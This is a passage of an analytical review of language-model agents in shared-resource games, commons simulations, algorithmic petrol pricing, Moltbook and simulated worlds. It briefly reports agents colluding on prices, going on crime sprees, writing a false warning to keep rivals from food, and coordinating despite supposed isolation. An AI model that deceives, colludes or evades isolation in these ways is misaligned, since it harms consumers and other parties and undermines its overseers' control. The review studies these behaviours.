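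| Broadcast | Average journey | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | Swung between the roads, less and less |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 min | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 min | About 96% stayed on one road |

Without a broadcast warning, the agents behaved like bar-goers who share a forecast. With the warning, most expected the others to switch roads and stayed where they were. When 47 agents used one road and three the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it lasted for 100 rounds in all ten runs because of how the model responded to the warning.

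Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody was warned and 95 when everybody was. About 70 per cent of agents chose the emptier road when they received only the travel times, but only 4 per cent did when they received the warning, so a mixture of the two came closer to an even split.

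The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but it lengthened their journeys by only three to five minutes. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason cut its average journey under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70–75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning.

Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning, about what they would have averaged by flipping coins. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When ten people shared the roads with ten GPT agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and the group again averaged 62 minutes. With five people and 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

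### Do different models crowd less?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, mixed models in a simpler game. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million weights. Each model read the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each of the last ten rounds and predicted the next number. From this prediction, the program calculated the probability f that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

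pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its disposition. At p = 1 it follows the forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. The seven agents started with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent scored a point if it used the resource without an overload or held back during one, and lost a point otherwise.

Johnson compared five populations. The first and simplest consisted of coin flippers that each used the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity. The second had identical models whose dispositions changed through reinforcement. The third had different models without learning, the fourth had different models with learning, and the fifth also let agents join groups with similar dispositions. Johnson calculated the results for the first two and ran each of the others 20 times for 500 rounds at every capacity.

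When the resource could serve fewer than four agents, the coin flippers overloaded it least and the identical learners most. Forming groups reduced overload among learners with different models, but with a capacity of one they still overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. When capacity was four or more, overload among these learners was close to zero without groups and slightly higher with them. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 per cent.

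Johnson's mathematical account starts from the group sizes, usually three, three and one. If the members of each group act together but the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd. Johnson argues that these smaller swings reduce overload when the resource is scarce, but this is true only if average demand is low enough. For example, with a capacity of two, a herd of seven that tries to use the resource half the time causes an overload in 50 per cent of rounds, while groups of three, three and one that each try half the time cause one in 75 per cent.

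The other part of the account is more convincing. If the two larger groups do opposite things, three or four agents use the resource in each round, which always exceeds a capacity of two but never a capacity of four.

Much of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. The starting dispositions average 0.5, so if the models make similar forecasts, about half the agents try to use the resource regardless of its capacity. The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource if they flipped fair coins, and how often if they flipped Johnson's coins, which are weighted to match capacity.

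| Capacity | Weighted coins | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than weighted coins when capacity is below half the population size and better when it is above. Johnson's curves cross at the same point, so the crossover may come largely from the chosen dispositions. At high capacity, avoiding overload partly means leaving the resource unused.

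The weighted coins also depend on knowing the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know, so comparing them with the different models does not isolate the effect of diversity. In a fairer comparison, between identical and different models that both learn, diversity reduced overload under scarcity, although Johnson's abstract says that diversity increases it.

Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" under scarcity. With a capacity of one, agents in groups that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds. But the resource worked in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so most of these wins came from holding back.

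The experiment is weak evidence of how capable agents behave, because its populations had at most 15 members, its models only continued a list of numbers, and the rules for forming groups were part of the program. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial models in groups of four competing for a resource that could serve two. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, compared with 31.25 per cent for agents choosing by coin flip. The runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness, so model size may not explain the difference between larger and smaller models.

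Coin flipping is also a strange benchmark for agents told to maximise their own score. An agent that uses the resource scores a point if at most one of the other three uses it, and an agent that holds back scores only if all three others use it. The two choices are equally likely to score when every agent uses the resource about 65 per cent of the time, which causes an overload in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what their incentives predict. The figure for the larger models fits poorly with another result in the paper, and the two can't both be right if they describe the same runs. That other result places 19 of 20 agents from the large-model experiments in a category that contributed to overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average.

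Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing populations that combine different models under the same message. Such tests would give better evidence of whether diversity prevents crowding among capable agents.

### A stock that can run out

Overfishing can destroy a fish stock permanently, whereas a crowded road is usable again the next day. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. The agents choose how much to take, discuss the result, and choose again. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the stock holds up to 100 units, whatever remains after a harvest doubles up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below five. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

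If five agents each take ten units from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 double back to 100 before the next round. The agents can continue for all 12 rounds and harvest 600 units. If each takes 11 instead, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth harvest uses up what is left, for a total of 195 units.

A single agent can still gain by taking too much. If one takes 20 units while the other four take 10 each, 40 remain and grow to 80. The group must limit its next harvest to 30 to restore the stock. If all five share this cut equally, the agent that took 20 gets six units more over the two rounds than if everyone had taken 10 each time, and each of the others gets four less.

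Few of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds that larger closed models survived more often. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments with other shared-benefit games in which better reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

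*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) shows how a group can fail even when its members find a solution. Five agents in a version of the GovSim fishery could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest condition, the fishery could not support all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

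### How much design does a good outcome need?

Changing how agents communicate can make a large difference. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes a fishing simulation from the MIT Media Lab in which six identical agents each tried to maximise their own catch over 35 rounds. In one version, the agents shared their decisions and reasoning with their neighbours. In the other, they used the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which each agent also stated how it would change its behaviour if conditions changed. A program running alongside each agent combined the neighbours' statements and used them to influence that agent's next decision.

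| | Shared decisions and reasoning | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |
| Fish stock after recovery phase | 29 | 701 |

Both groups overfished at first, reducing the fish stock from about 2,500 to under 200. With the protocol, the agents then cut back at about the same time, and the stock recovered. Without it, one agent often fished heavily while another held back. Chopra concludes that better interaction made the difference, since the agents and their goals were the same in both groups. However, the protocol changed both what the agents told one another and how that information affected their decisions, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The article also comes from the project that developed the protocol, and it doesn't report the number of runs.

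Trading rules can affect how much agents gain from trade. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four buyers and four sellers under five sets of rules, keeping their values and costs fixed. When a program collected sealed offers and matched buyers with sellers, the agents achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade. When random pairs had to agree on a price, they achieved 56.4 per cent. The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81 per cent in random pairs but only 35 per cent in an auction where agents arrived one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in the auction.

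How much a designer must do depends partly on whether the good outcome is already an equilibrium. On the two roads, an instruction to flip a coin would beat every broadcast that Ezaki and colleagues tested on 50 agents, and no agent would gain by ignoring it. With four agents and room for two, the same instruction would reduce overload, but an agent would gain by ignoring it and always using the resource. Against three coin flippers, that agent would score in half of all rounds, while one that always held back would score in only an eighth. A limit of ten fish each has the same weakness, so a designer would also need to penalise overuse or give the agents a way to do so.

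## Do such equilibria appear outside controlled experiments?

An experimenter can run the same population 40 times, add committed agents or force a seller to cut its price. Outside the laboratory there is usually only one population with one history, so it is hard to tell an equilibrium from a coincidence. A convincing case needs a pattern that lasts, since a burst of similar behaviour may be over the next day. The pattern should also return after a disturbance, which shows that the agents' own responses maintain it. Finally, some comparison has to rule out shared training or instructions as the cause, because thousands of copies of one language model might end their messages in the same way without ever interacting.

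### German petrol stations

The strongest case comes from markets. In 2017, pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to petrol stations in Germany. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so researchers and rival programs can follow prices closely. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed.

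Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. An earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues (2021), used three measures and classified about 30 per cent as adopters.

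Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them. With this correction, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, or 9 per cent in the paper's earlier version.

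Higher margins could simply mean that the software predicts demand better. To check this, the researchers compared stations with different competitors. The figures in the table come from the 2021 version.

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

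The 2024 version found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software. Better predictions should have raised a lone adopter's margins too, so the software seems to have weakened competition.

The speed of retaliation may explain why both rivals had to adopt the software. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents. If one cuts its price by 1 cent and attracts half of its rival's customers, it earns €13.50 an hour instead of €10. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €9 an hour until prices recover. If that takes ten hours, the first station loses €10 over that period. The cut is still profitable if the rival takes five hours to match it, because the first station gains €17.50 in the meantime. If the rival matches it within 15 minutes, the first station gains less than €1 and loses money overall.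 A station with fast software can still profit by undercutting a slower rival, so both have a reason to leave prices alone only if both respond quickly.

The stations' behaviour fits this account. Assad and colleagues found that where two rival stations had both adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Fast reactions alone should have raised them sooner, so the delay suggests that the programs first had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, as the simulated Q-learners did. Something else that changed during that year could be responsible.

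These immediate responses are the closest the study comes to testing a disturbance. They show that rivals retaliate against a price cut, but not that prices later return to the higher level, as they did in the simulations. The evidence that high margins last is also limited, because most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data for the 2021 version end in December 2018, so a typical pair has only about six months of higher margins.

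The comparison between markets also does not show whether rivals used the same software. Clark and Ershov point out that if they did, the program could gather data from competitors and coordinate their prices. High prices would then be partly due to a common designer. By 2023, plaintiffs in more than 20 lawsuits had made a similar claim about RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Clark and Ershov propose a census of pricing software, which would show whether margins also rise when rivals use different programs. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands they discuss.

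Other field studies also point to higher prices, though not always from the same cause. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found pricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with collusion without an agreement, and Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Brown and MacKay's finding seems to conflict with the petrol station result, where one adopter made no difference. But in their model, prices can rise without collusion, because a slow seller that expects a faster one to undercut any price it sets has less reason to compete. Faster technology could therefore raise prices in some markets even if no two programs deter each other.

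### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in themed forums called submolts, while people configure the agents and watch. It has a large population and frequent contact, so it is a natural place to test whether these are enough to make agents converge.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the site's activity up to 8 February, when 38,830 agents had written about 290,000 posts. The study used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average of each day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained very different. The stable average therefore did not mean that the agents agreed, just as the balanced average in rock-paper-scissors came from three groups of specialists.

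Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learned from votes by dividing each agent's posts into blocks, for example of ten, and identifying the most and least popular 30 per cent of each block. An agent that learns from votes should write its next block more like the popular posts and less like the unpopular ones. On average, the agents did neither, and the results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect either, as the commenter's later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones.

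The researchers also asked agents, in 45 posts, to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of these requests received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which were conflicting. The most influential accounts in the network of comments changed from day to day.

These tests cover only unusually busy agents over less than two weeks. They required 20 posts before and 20 after each comment, so an agent needed at least 40 posts to be included, while the average author had written between seven and eight. The "popular" and "unpopular" posts in many blocks may also have had nearly the same scores, since the median post in a later archive of the site had a score of zero.

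Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*, using data on 148,000 agents up to the end of February. They report that agents respond strongly to votes and post more after their most upvoted post, especially if they are popular. Both studies could be right, because votes might affect how much an agent writes without affecting what it writes about.

But the measure in *MoltNet*, the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, depends on how many posts the agent wrote. An agent with a single post always scores zero. If the most upvoted post falls at a random place in the sequence, the expected share is 25 per cent for an agent with two posts and 45 per cent for one with ten. Popular agents probably wrote more posts, so they would score higher even if votes had no effect on them.

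Feng and colleagues also looked for shared norms, and in 130 of 189 submolts they found at least one group of similar posts that a language model classified as following a clear norm. But some of this uniformity was designed. About 57 per cent of all posts in their data used the fixed format of a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, and well over half of those appeared on a single day, 9 February. The agents posting them were following written rules, perhaps in the hope of profit, so these posts provide little evidence about whether conventions form by themselves.

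Of 886 posts that discussed the flood in forums devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints. Complaints are evidence of an effective norm only if they change what other agents do. The flood probably explains why the two studies differ in the share of posts that received comments. The share was about 81 per cent in the data of Li, Li and Zhou, which end the day before the flood, but only 34 per cent in the data of Feng and colleagues.

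### Changing members instead of changing minds

A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), analysed 42 submolts over the 18 weeks to 6 May. It did find that posts became significantly more similar in 12 of them, but they became significantly less similar in eight. The difference between the submolts' vocabularies also grew by about a third on a standard measure.

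Individual agents do not seem to have changed how they wrote. When Li, Han and colleagues looked only at agents that had been active in at least ten of the 18 weeks, convergence was no longer significant in any of the submolts that had converged. They argue that these submolts converged because their membership changed. A newcomer's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the submolt it joined, compared with 0.34 to another submolt chosen at random. Agents whose posts were typical of their submolt also stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4.

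This could be a form of selection without imitation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Submolts with higher agent turnover converged less, whereas we would expect them to converge more if new arrivals drove convergence. The researchers' explanation is that a shared style needs a stable core of members.

Newcomers may also be similar simply because an agent told to discuss cybersecurity will post in a cybersecurity forum. Li, Han and colleagues tried to rule this out using the agents' public profiles, which explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in similarity. But they could not see the system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent's owner gives it, so shared instructions remain a possible cause. The differences between submolts were growing and had not been shown to settle.

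Much of the contact on Moltbook is also superficial. *Interaction Theater* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of comments shared no distinctive words with the post they appeared under, and only 5 per cent were part of a threaded conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also describes parallel reactions and posts that attract little engagement.

Agents do react to what is in front of them. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a program to classify the tone of about 1.5 million comments. Replies to negative messages were negative 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for comments overall. But more than half of the replies to negative messages were neutral, and the researchers found little evidence that a negative tone spread from one day to the next. (A negative post may also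 simply concern a subject that attracts negative replies.)

Moltbook shows that a large population with frequent contact can fail to converge. This does not contradict the naming-game experiments, because agents there earned points for matching and saw their partners' recent choices. An agent on Moltbook gains little besides votes by writing like the others, and it may not remember the votes. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the features of Moltbook's agents, but Li, Han and colleagues say the agents do not seem to have explicit memory of their own past.

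### Open-ended worlds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated. A single incident cannot show whether such coordination is stable, so the report does not establish that the agents had reached an equilibrium.

The same caution applies to Emergence World, a simulation by the AI company Emergence. *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (Live Science, 2026) describes language-model agents that share resources in this world for weeks or months and receive live news and weather. Some of them went on crime sprees. The project's researchers say this happened because the agents had time to develop distinct personalities. Testing that explanation would require restarting the same world several times and also giving the same prompts to agents with no shared history. Without such tests,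 the crime sprees show only what happened in particular runs. To repeat a run exactly, the researchers would also need to record the live news and play it back.

TerraLingua, a simulated world from the technology company Cognizant, has a better mechanism for lasting patterns because its agents can leave written notes that remain after they die. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) explains that the agents move around a grid, collect energy, see only what is nearby and eventually die. In one run, an agent ordered all the others to report to a certain place, and other agents wrote notes rejecting the order. Another agent wrote a false warning to keep its competitors away from food. These are single episodes, and a different run might contain neither.

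Farewell notes were more common, and many agents wrote them near the end of their lives. But the agents knew they were mortal, and a language model trained on human writing might compose a farewell in that situation without influence from other agents. The notes also gave no direct survival advantage, so better survival is unlikely to have reinforced the habit. Placing one agent alone in the world would show whether it writes a farewell anyway.

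Notes about routes and food are a more promising case, because later agents can use and add to them. A convention for writing such notes could outlast the agents that started it. Researchers could delete the notes halfway through a run and see whether the agents return to the same convention or invent a new one.

Populations that evolve from scratch avoid the problem of shared training on human text. In one ecological simulation with more than 60,000 agents, each agent has its own neural network and no explicit reward. Agents reproduce with mutations, and those that survive leave more descendants. Foraging by sight, travel to distant resources and predation all evolved. Some of these behaviours appeared only when the environment and population were large enough, and larger scales made them more stable and consistent.

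That consistency is better evidence than a single dramatic episode, and selection is a clear form of reinforcement. But this does not establish an equilibrium, since predators and prey can persist for a long time while their numbers and strategies keep changing. A direct test would be to remove all the predators from a population where predation had become common and see whether predation evolves again.
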